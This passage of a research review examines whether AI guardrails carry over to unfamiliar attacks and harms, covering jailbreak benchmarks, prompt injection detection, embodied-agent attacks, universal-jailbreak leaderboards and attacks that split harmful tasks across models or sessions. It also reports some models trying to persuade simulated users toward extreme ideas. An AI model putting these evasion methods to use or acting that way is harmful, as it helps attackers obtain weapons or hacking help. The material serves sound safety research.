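The value of protecting one route also depends on what protects the others. Guarding only route B at the start would have prevented nothing, since nobody was using it. But once everyone has moved there, cutting its success rate to 3% would send them back to route A, and successes would fall from 30 to 4. That would prevent 26 successes, more than the 10 that the guardrail on route A prevented. So the fact that nobody uses a route now is a poor reason to leave it unguarded.

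### How often criminals switch

Criminologists call this kind of switching displacement. A well-known case is the introduction of metal detectors and passenger screening at airports in the early 1970s. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, summarises a review of five studies. The review found that tighter airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings per unit of time but about 6.8 more terrorist events of other kinds, such as bombings and hostage-taking. It found no statistically significant effect on the two combined, though this does not prove that the changes cancelled out exactly, and most of the data ended in 1988. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, later studied groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They found displacement in some respects and, in others,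 a benefit that spread beyond aircraft.

How far attackers switch methods when one is blocked depends on the alternatives, as payment cards show. When many countries introduced chip cards, which made forged cards harder to use in shops, fraud moved to remote purchases such as those made online. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, found no such surge in the United States, where the change began in 2015. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, remote fraud on ordinary debit cards rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, then by less than two cents in the next two years. Hayashi suggests this was possibly because criminals could still use the magnetic stripe in shops, so they had less need to switch, and because American companies had already protected remote purchases relatively well.

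Criminals do not always switch. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, they found displacement in 26% of the 572 instances where researchers had looked for it. In 27%, the benefit spread to crimes or places the project had not targeted. Researchers had looked for a change of method, the kind of displacement closest to a new jailbreak, in 49 instances and found it in 22% of them. These are shares of instances, not of criminals, so they cannot be used as *s* in the example. They may also understate displacement, because some criminals move to offences that victims rarely report or police rarely detect.

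The Center explains that career criminals and people motivated by money are more likely to switch, while opportunists often give up. People also prefer methods they already know. This suggests that a guardrail might deter a curious amateur but only redirect a determined group. However, AI misuse could involve more switching than burglary does, because some jailbreaks are just text. Once someone publishes a prompt that works, others can copy it with almost no effort.

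Some estimates of AI risk do not account for people who respond to guardrails by asking for a different kind of help. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, assume that novices would make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model, and would just spend longer getting past the guardrails.

### Vassilev's proof about finite guardrails

Even if developers tested every known attack, someone might invent a new one. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that this will always be possible, because no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. His proof, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

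Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation and that a policy determines which prompts the system blocks. A "checker", his general term for guardrails, accepts a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The main version of his argument also assumes that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. The policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, since adding an irrelevant sentence to a blocked prompt makes a longer one that is also blocked.

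The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*", where *n* is a length in bits. It has four steps:

1. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. A search program could then go through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found a prompt with a valid proof, and output that prompt.
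3. The search program can be short. The only part of it that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, and writing one million in binary takes just 20 bits.
4. If *n* is large enough, the search program is shorter than *n* bits. But it outputs a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

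No checker can therefore verify every truth about blocked prompts. Vassilev concludes from this that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, and NIST presented the result that way when it announced the proof in June 2026.

That conclusion does not follow from the theorem alone. The truth that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. The policy also already blocks the prompts used in the proof. The theorem applies even to a rule that blocks every prompt, though nothing gets past such a rule. That rule would be useless in practice, so a convincing proof would have to require that guardrails let ordinary requests through, which Vassilev's theorem does not do.

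Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev's second theorem addresses this case, but it also concerns the length of programs and leaves the same step unproved. He makes a stronger practical point that there are too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

His informal argument is also more persuasive than the theorem. Guardrails have to interpret language, and people can express the same intention in endless ways. A request to explain how people break the encryption banks use might come from a historian, a student or a thief. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, supports this argument with its finding that attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models.

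### A prompt that exists and a prompt someone can find

Even if some prompt can always get past the guardrails, Vassilev's proof does not show how hard it is to find. Suppose one prompt in a thousand gets past one company's guardrail and one in a trillion gets past another's. An attacker trying a million random prompts a day would need, on average, about a minute and a half to get past the first and about 2,700 years to get past the second. Vassilev's conclusion would be true of both. Real attackers do not search at random and may be much faster, so developers have to measure how hard their guardrails are to get past.

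Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for finding weaknesses. In NIST's announcement, he says the aim is to make finding new ones take more resources than attackers have, and he recommends continual testing and updating to achieve this. Clymer and colleagues suggest a lower standard, that evading the guardrails should take more time than the model's help would save. If the guardrails meet that standard, a jailbreak may exist but give the attacker no net benefit, so the blind spot is not exploitable.

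Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give another impossibility proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that reads prompts before they reach a model and runs much faster than the model does. They prove that for some models, an attacker can easily create harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones. The attacker hides the harmful instruction in a computational puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not. Unlike Vassilev, Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept most innocent prompts, so blocking everything does not count as a solution.

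The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that certain puzzles take a long time to solve. It shows only that vulnerable models exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways. So the proof does not establish that any commercial chatbot has this weakness. But it identifies a specific risk for developers who save money by putting a small, fast classifier in front of a large model, since the model may be able to decode requests that the classifier can't.

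### What only measurement can supply

Testers have to measure how much protection carries over from one attack to another, because it can't be worked out from theory. They can do this by trying both attacks on the same requests and recording which attempts succeed. In the example with two routes, if the guardrail built for route A also halved the success rate of route B, 15 attackers would succeed after everyone switched to route B, instead of 30. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update warns that safeguards developed in training may not carry over to the more varied settings in which people use increasingly autonomous AI systems.

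Theory also doesn't establish how many attackers will switch to a different attack. A test with a fixed list of attacks can't measure this, because the testers chose the attacks in advance. Measuring it requires testers who are free to change their methods, or records of what real attackers did after a guardrail was introduced. One company's records won't include attackers who moved to another company's model.

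## Guardrails tested against attacks and harms they were not built for

Researchers measure how far protection carries over by changing either the attack or the harm while keeping the other the same. The earliest results come from image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. With pictures, experimenters can control exactly how one attack differs from another.

### Image classifiers and unfamiliar distortions

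Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested five kinds of attack on classifiers that sorted photographs into 100 classes. Three kinds changed the colours of pixels, with a limit on the change to each pixel, on the sum of all the changes, or on the sum of their squares. The fourth altered the picture in the mathematical form that JPEG files use for compression, and the fifth stretched and warped it. Each kind came in six or seven strengths, for a total of 32 attacks. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against each kind at a range of strengths, then tried every attack on every classifier.

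Training a classifier against strong warping helped it resist that attack but made it less accurate under the other four kinds. A developer who tested only for warping would have missed this loss of accuracy.

Some kinds of training gave better protection against other attacks. Classifiers trained under the limit on squared changes did slightly worse against per-pixel attacks than classifiers trained on those attacks, but better against everything else. Researchers at the time more often trained against per-pixel attacks, so the popular choice probably didn't give the broadest protection.

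Kang and colleagues also found that comparing weak versions of one attack with strong versions of another can create a false impression of transfer or its absence, because testers may mistake the effect of attack strength for the effect of attack type. They therefore drew only conclusions that held across a range of strengths.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained classifiers against all three pixel limits at once. Earlier methods had built a separate attack of each kind for every training picture, then trained on the most damaging one or on all of them. Maini and colleagues built a single attack in small steps, choosing at each step the kind of change that most increased the classifier's error. For comparison, they also trained classifiers against only one kind of attack. The table shows how often each classifier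 correctly read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection.

| Trained against | Accuracy under per-pixel attacks | Under squared-change attacks | Under summed-change attacks | Under the worst of the three for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel attacks only | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Squared-change attacks only | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Summed-change attacks only | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
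| All three, with the new method | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

Every classifier in the table correctly classified at least 98% of unaltered digits, so ordinary testing would not have revealed these differences. The classifier that was 90.3% accurate against the attack it was trained on was almost useless against an attacker who could choose among the three attacks.

The new method reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the better of the earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6%. Planning for several attacks therefore worked much better than planning for one, but it reduced accuracy under per-pixel attacks on the digits from 90.3% to 62.7%. This is a practical example of the conflict between defences that Tramèr and Boneh proved for a simpler task.

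Transfer also depended on the pictures. On the photographs, a classifier trained only on per-pixel attacks scored 57.3% under squared-change attacks, close to the 61.6% scored by a classifier trained on those attacks. But it scored only 16.0% under summed-change attacks. The developer could not have known about this difference without testing both attacks.

### Chat guardrails and unfamiliar jailbreaks

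Attackers have far more freedom with language than with pixels. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic study of guardrails against jailbreaks, tested nine guardrails against nine jailbreak methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, freely downloadable model from Meta. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answers were harmful.

The simplest guardrail, a perplexity filter, blocks text that looks statistically unnatural. Its inventors designed it to stop attacks that add computer-generated gibberish to a request. It stopped 38% of those attacks and none of the other eight kinds, which use more natural-sounding text.

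More advanced guardrails also had uneven coverage. The table compares Prompt Guard, a small, fast classifier from Meta, with a version of GuardReasoner that reasons step by step about each request before the model answers. The last column gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer when the model relied only on its refusal training.

| Type of attack | Got past Prompt Guard | Got past GuardReasoner | Harmful answers with no guardrail |
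|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that people shared online | 0% | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| Automatic variations on human-written jailbreaks | 0% | 2% | 49% |
| Computer-generated gibberish | 8% | 0% | 13% |
| Readable text from an evolutionary search | 42% | 1% | 2% |
| Requests that another AI model rewrites | 94% | 7% | 13% |
| Requests split into parts | 94% | 36% | 10% |
| Requests in Bengali | 100% | 34.9% | 4.4% |
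| Conversations planned in advance | 99.5% | 74% | 22.7% |
| Conversations that adapt to the model's replies | 100% | 96% | 91% |

Prompt Guard blocked every jailbreak in the top two rows and almost none in the bottom five. Someone who tested it only on jailbreaks collected from the web would have concluded that it blocks them all. Wang and colleagues even ranked it first overall, because their ranking averaged security with speed, memory use and false positives.

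Requests that get past a guardrail do not always produce harmful answers. Prompt Guard let through all 315 requests in Bengali, but only 4.4% of them produced a harmful answer, the same rate as with no guardrail. The model's own behaviour mostly explains why so few did, through refusals or perhaps weaker Bengali. When requests were split into parts, the model also stopped most of those that the guardrails missed.

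Against conversations planned in advance, the SmoothLLM guardrail raised the rate of harmful answers from 22.7% with no guardrail to 89.3%. SmoothLLM scrambles some characters in several copies of a request and compares the model's replies, which disrupts gibberish attacks but should matter less for ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues suggest that character changes mainly work against attacks that rely on gibberish. That would explain a lack of protection but not such a large rise, so the figure needs an independent check before anyone generalizes from it.

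### Long conversations

Even guardrails that read the conversation as well as the latest message can fail in long exchanges. Wang and colleagues tested three of them. Attacks planned in advance succeeded in 10.7% to 22.3% of cases, compared with 22.7% with no guardrail. None of the three reduced the success rate of attacks that adapted to the model's replies, which was 95% or 96% with a guardrail and 91% without one.

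Gradient Cuff was the only guardrail that clearly reduced the success of the adaptive conversations, and 64% still succeeded. It checks how small changes to the input affect the model's tendency to refuse, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. It also blocked 8.3% of ordinary requests in one collection, more than any other guardrail in the study.

The model's own refusals also held up far better in short exchanges. The same 100 harmful requests produced harmful answers 13% of the time when an attacking model rewrote them as single messages, and 91% of the time when the attack ran over a conversation. Length alone may not account for the difference, because the conversations also used a stronger attacking model and a more elaborate search. Adaptation alone does not explain it, because both attacks adapted to their target. A developer who tests refusals only with single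 messages would miss most of the risk from an attacker willing to hold a longer conversation.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is small and was already old in 2025. Newer commercial models may do much better in long conversations, but the study gives no estimate for them. The method of comparing single messages with conversations on the same requests should carry over to newer systems.

### Prompt injection

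Prompt injection is a harder test of whether guardrails transfer to new threats, because the attacker is not the user and the planted instruction may look harmless on its own.

Wang and colleagues tested the guardrails that are themselves language models on 203 prompt injections from a public collection. No injection took over a guardrail and made it produce irrelevant output instead of a safety judgment, but the guardrails had only modest success in recognising the injections as attacks.

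So jailbreak guardrails offer some protection against prompt injection, but it is unreliable. The experiment measured only detection, not whether a model would have obeyed the injections that the guardrails missed or had any tools it could have used to do damage.

### From conversation to action

Refusal training mostly teaches a model what not to say, but when a model controls a machine, its actions are what matter. Several of the same researchers later examined this problem in embodied agents, AI systems that act through a real or simulated body. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated household in which a language model planned a robot's movements. The researchers gave the model 300 dangerous instructions, involving hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and 300 safe ones. They used five kinds of attack to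 disguise the dangerous instructions.

The six guardrails include Llama Guard 3 Vision, designed to check chat conversations about images, and EMBGuard, designed for embodied agents. The table shows how often the harm occurred in simulation when GPT-4o planned the movements and each guardrail read only the instruction's text.

| Type of attack | No guardrail | Chat guardrail (Llama Guard) | Robot guardrail (EMBGuard) |
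|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the harmful act in innocent words | 32.4% | 24.8% | 16.4% |
| Invents a harmless context | 55.3% | 21.0% | 20.1% |
| Seeks the movements even if the model refuses in words | 48.1% | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| Adds computer-generated text | 53.2% | 32.7% | 21.0% |
| Uses an AI model that keeps revising the request | 49.7% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Average | 47.7% | 20.1% | 19.7% |

On average, the chat guardrail did almost as well as the purpose-built one, which is good evidence that protection can carry over to a new setting. A likely reason is that an order to start a fire reads much the same whether it goes to a chatbot or a robot, so a filter for dangerous text can recognise both. The chat guardrail made the least difference against the attack that describes the act in innocent words, which removes the dangerous wording such a filter relies on.

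The two guardrails also have different weak spots that the averages don't show. An attacker who knew both would use computer-generated text against the chat guardrail and repeated revision against the robot guardrail, and would succeed about a third of the time against either. The attacks adapted to the model that planned the movements rather than to the guardrails, so an attacker who studied the guardrails might succeed more often.

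Adding pictures weakened both guardrails. When Llama Guard also saw the robot's view of the room, harm rose from 20.1% to 28.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures mostly showed ordinary household objects, which may have made dangerous instructions look safer. The result may not hold for guardrails that do more than simply combine the two kinds of input.

RoboSafe, which checks each movement just before the robot makes it, gave the strongest protection. It cut harm to 5.8%, but it interfered with 91% of the safe instructions. The robot completed only 11.3% of the safe tasks, compared with 64.8% with no guardrail. Llama Guard, which reads only text, stopped 2.7% of the safe instructions. Claims of broad protection are therefore hard to interpret without false-positive rates.

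The third attack in the table directly exploits the fact that a model may say it refuses and still list the movements. With no guardrail, nearly half of these attempts ended in simulated harm. But the benchmark has no matching test in ordinary chat, so it does not measure how much of GPT-4o's refusal training was lost when it planned movements. A household robot with 17 basic actions also does not represent a software agent that can send email, run code and move money. Good results in chat are weak evidence that such an agent is safe.

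### The same attacks in five fields

The *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the largest comparison in which the attack stays the same and the harm changes. It covers tests from June and July 2026 on commercial models from four companies, with their developers' guardrails in place.

FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Each attack combined one main way of framing the request with optional additions, such as an invented persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. FAR.AI drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

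The requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Of the 72 requests in each field, half were openly harmful, and half were technical requests that stated no bad intent but had little legitimate use. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a field (54 of 72).

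Three automated graders scored every reply. An attack counted as successful only if the reply complied, answered the actual request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
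| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one field. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. The costs are the model usage fees that someone with FAR.AI's software would expect to pay, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting a real attacker's spending.

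The attacker's skill mattered a great deal for the two weaker models. Only 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 46% of the expert's. For Grok 4.5 the figures were 6.3% and 77%. A developer who assumed that attackers pick techniques at random would have badly underestimated one who knew which techniques tend to work. Random attacks were still a good guide to which fields were weakest, because they almost always did best in the same fields as the expert's attacks.

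FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone build a weapon. The low costs show that attackers could get past some guardrails, which meets only the second of the three conditions for an exploitable blind spot. It is still unknown whether the answers added anything to existing tools. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models less capable, but FAR.AI cites newer work in which this effect disappeared as models improved.

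### Grok's improvement in biology

Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from 10 to 0 in biology but stayed about the same or rose in each of the other four fields. Random attacks found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer model.

This is the clearest case of protection against one harm not carrying over to others. FAR.AI used the same jailbreak techniques in every field, so if SpaceXAI had made the model better at recognising them, the other fields should have improved too. The pattern fits a guardrail aimed at biological content better than one aimed at jailbreaks in general, but this is an inference, because FAR.AI tested the models from outside and could not see what the company had changed.

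Biology also stood apart in Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak at random shows.

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |

FAR.AI says developers have put the most effort into guarding against biological weapons and hacking. But the cost for hacking was only slightly higher than for the neglected fields, so effort alone does not explain the results in the table.

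Some of the contrast could come from the requests. Experts who reviewed the technical requests disagreed more about those on chemistry and explosives, where a dangerous procedure can resemble ordinary industrial work. But the models refused nearly all of those requests when FAR.AI sent them without a jailbreak. The experts agreed that the requests about radiological and nuclear weapons and about hacking were clearly harmful, and jailbreaks for those requests also took little effort.

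The graders' errors are a more serious concern. FAR.AI's staff checked a sample by hand and found that the graders had missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 5 of 44 in hacking. If the graders missed a third of successes for every attack, even a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the bar. But some of the zeros in biology may be due to jailbreaks that the graders missed.

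The fall from 10 to 0 is more reliable than the zeros themselves because the same graders scored both versions of Grok, but it could still exaggerate the improvement. If the ten attacks share a technique, they may exploit a single weakness that one fix could remove. An attack that fell from 76% to 74% would also no longer be counted, even though it would be almost as useful as before.

Even a real improvement may protect the public less than the biology result alone suggests, because someone who could not get help with a pathogen could use much the same jailbreaks on the same model to seek help with chemicals or explosives.

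### Two models with no universal jailbreaks

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, however, are strong evidence that narrow protection is not inevitable. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each model in five fields and found no universal jailbreak, whether the attacks came from chance or from an expert. In *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), the security company F5 also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest on its own index.

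The result does not prove that guardrails built for one field also protect against harms in another. Anthropic, for example, has separate classifiers for hacking, so its success against hacking may come from planning for it rather than from its work on biology. The explosives results suggest broader protection more strongly, because Anthropic's 2025 standard for dangerous weapons did not list explosives. Either its guardrails covered harms beyond that list, or Anthropic had since extended them to explosives.

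FAR.AI credits the two companies' results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. The companies may screen the request, the model's reasoning and the reply separately, so an attack that gets past one screen still has to get past the others. This explanation is plausible, but FAR.AI did not test it by switching layers off.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that both models held against every attack it ran, but all of those attacks were fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises each attempt based on the model's response, often many times, because they cost too much to run at this scale. It acknowledges that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Guardrails also performed worst against adaptive conversations in the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

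Xander Davies's team has worked with most of the leading AI companies on jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, he reported that the team had found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it tested, although safety work had made this much harder. His examples include ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in 2025, so his findings do not cover Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They do suggest that a perfect score against fixed attacks does not show that a model can withstand a skilled team with time to adapt.

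Even among fixed attacks, 1,000 random failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. In a collection of more than 100 million combinations, that could be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make this less likely but do not rule it out, so the cost estimate is more informative than the absence of successes.

All the attacks also took place in chat, without tools or instructions hidden in documents. The test supports the conclusion that these two companies can protect a chatbot in several fields against techniques that are already public, but not that they can protect the same models working as agents.

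### Persuasion, a harm of a different kind

In all five fields, the dangerous part of an answer is usually technical information. Persuasion is different because an attempt to radicalise someone may contain no secret facts. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade simulated users to accept harmful ideas, including incitement to violence. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that many leading models did so in their ordinary public versions, without a jailbreak.

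After FAR.AI told the companies about this harm, the rate of attempts fell sharply in newer versions of Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. The companies could therefore reduce the harm considerably once someone had pointed it out, but their existing protections had not covered it well enough.

The improvement did not last in every company's models. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, but that Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than an earlier version. Protection can fail to carry over from one version of a product to the next, as well as from one harm to another, so new versions need testing even when earlier ones did well.

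### Predicting where protection will hold

Whether a guardrail works against an unfamiliar attack seems to depend on what it detects. It has a fair chance if the attack still contains the feature it looks for, as when a chat filter recognises a dangerous order to a robot. Its earlier success means very little once an attack removes that feature, as an attack written in natural language does when the filter looks for gibberish. A developer can often predict this by asking what an attacker would have to change to make a harmful request look normal to the guardrail.

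It is harder to predict whether a guardrail built for one harm will work against another, because it may detect the jailbreak, the dangerous subject or both. A guardrail that detects the jailbreak should help in every field, while one that detects the subject helps only in the fields its developer included. Grok's results suggest the second kind. Developers could check by testing the same set of attacks in every field before and after each change, which would also reveal whether a change helped in one field and hurt in another.

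Combining guardrails helps only if they miss different attacks. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of a guardrail called WildGuard, one that reads only the request and one that also reads the reply. Automatic variations on human-written jailbreaks produced no harmful answers with the request-only version, compared with 9% with the other. For requests split into parts, the rates were 8% with the request-only version and 6% with the other, so a developer could expect some benefit from using both. But when conversations adapted to the model's replies, 96% of attacks succeeded with one version and 95% with the other, so using both would probably have stopped very few of them.

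## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Most guardrail tests involve one model, one account and one conversation, but an attacker can use several of each. The attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, which researchers call decomposition, then ask for the parts separately and combine the answers elsewhere.

A university writing centre faces a similar problem if its tutors may advise students but not write their essays. A student asks one tutor for an outline, another for a sample opening, a third for help with the evidence and a fourth to smooth the transitions. Each tutor follows the rules, and a supervisor watching any one session would find nothing wrong, but together the tutors have written most of the essay. They could catch this by keeping notes under each student's name, but not if the student gave a new name each time or also visited tutors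 at another university. AI companies have the same difficulty when a user splits a harmful task across conversations, accounts or competitors' models.

### Two models that pass alone and fail together

Earlier researchers had pointed out that a model can help with a harmful task by answering its harmless parts. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, extended this to attackers who use several models. At each step, the attacker chooses a model and a question, and succeeds if they eventually get a harmful result.

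Many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent work with easy but malicious work. An attacker can complete such a task without jailbreaking a frontier model (one of the most capable models), which would refuse the task as a whole. The attacker gives the frontier model only the innocent work and gives the malicious work to a weaker, freely downloadable model that rarely refuses.

Jones and colleagues tried two ways of splitting tasks. In manual decomposition, a person chose the parts. In automated decomposition, the weak model generated harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The table shows one pair of models for each of three tasks. The "alone" columns give a single model's better result from asking it directly or, where tested, from splitting the task and using that model for every part.

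| Task | Who split it | Weak model alone | Frontier model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | A person | 3.3% (Llama 2 70B) | 0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 42.7% |
| Nude images in unrealistic settings | A person | 2% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0% (DALL-E 3) | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | The weak model | 10.8% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 1.5% (Claude 3 Opus) | 21.5% |

The fourth task was to write tweets that would turn particular readers against a politician, with GPT-4 simulating the readers. Combining Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus improved results by 5% when the tweets had to persuade one reader and by 33% when they had to persuade two.

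The code result in the table comes from the pair of models with the largest gain. Mistral 7B wrote working code with the required flaw 24.3% of the time on its own and 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus, so it reached about half of the combined rate without a frontier model. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the code and scripts and an AI model wrote the tasks, but the gaps are large enough that better judging would probably not reverse them.

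A developer who tested Claude 3 Opus alone would have correctly recorded a success rate of zero for flawed code, but that figure badly understates what an attacker could do with a second model. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination, and testing again after release, because each new model from any company creates new pairs.

### A benchmark for covert attackers

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found two faults in earlier tests. A web search or an unguarded open model could answer most of the questions, so the tests could not measure uplift. Leading models also answered many of the questions without refusing, leaving an attacker no guardrail to get past.

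To fix both faults, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing collection on dangerous knowledge to make them more harmful. They then filtered the 4,800 results:

1. Three strong models had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
2. Claude models with safety training had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
3. Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions and some on hacking.

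Agreement between models is only a stand-in for a correct answer, since they may share a mistake.

The benchmark scores misuse and detectability separately. The misuse rate is the share of questions an attacker answers correctly, and uplift is that rate minus the weak model's score on its own. For each model, the table gives the misuse rate on the biology questions for the best of four jailbreak methods and the better of two versions of decomposition.

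| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage against GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the harmless-looking parts but about 1% of the original questions. A company that judged GPT-5 by its resistance to jailbreaks would have overestimated how well the model was protected against attackers who split harmful tasks into parts.

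The comparison probably overstates the benefit of decomposition a little. On these multiple-choice questions, a refusal scores nothing, whereas the weak model that assembles the parts can always guess. The weak model's own score, which was close to random guessing, is therefore a fairer baseline than GPT-5's 1.3%. Decomposition also raised scores much less on the hacking questions than on the biology questions.

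Brown and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell parts of refused questions from parts of questions that models normally answer. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chat guardrail Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposition. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, so decomposition was still harder to detect than jailbreaks.

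### Results with newer models

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of delivering the same parts of a harmful task to nine models, including several from 2026. The tasks were to produce a phishing kit and a simple incendiary device. An attempt succeeded if it earned at least half the points on a list of components. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they were spread over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when they were in separate conversations. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures with separate conversations.

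Results differed greatly between models, which the average doesn't show. Splitting the tasks barely helped against Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on the incendiary device and never produced the phishing page or email, however the parts were presented. That is encouraging, but it covers only two tasks. Isak and Dressman also accessed every model through GitHub Copilot, a coding product, so the results may differ elsewhere.

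*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the splitting and reassembly fixed and changed only the model that answered the parts. The study split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and had four AI judges decide which reassembled answer would help an attacker more. Larger models in the Qwen and Gemma families tended to give more useful answers than smaller ones. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and 19.2% in part, but Liao and colleagues found that partly refused answers could still be useful. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports a related trend, with the harmless outputs of each new frontier model being more useful for training a weaker one.

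Liao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why size might matter. Let *k* be the number of questions, and let Δ be the model's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers are from those of an ideal model that had learned its training data perfectly. Then:

|actual risk − ideal model's risk| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

Risk means the probability that the assembled answers are harmful. As a model improves, Δ shrinks and the model's risk must approach the ideal model's, whether that is high or low, so the theorem does not prove that larger models are more dangerous. With five questions, the bound is already useless once Δ reaches 0.4, because it then allows any risk from 0 to 100%.

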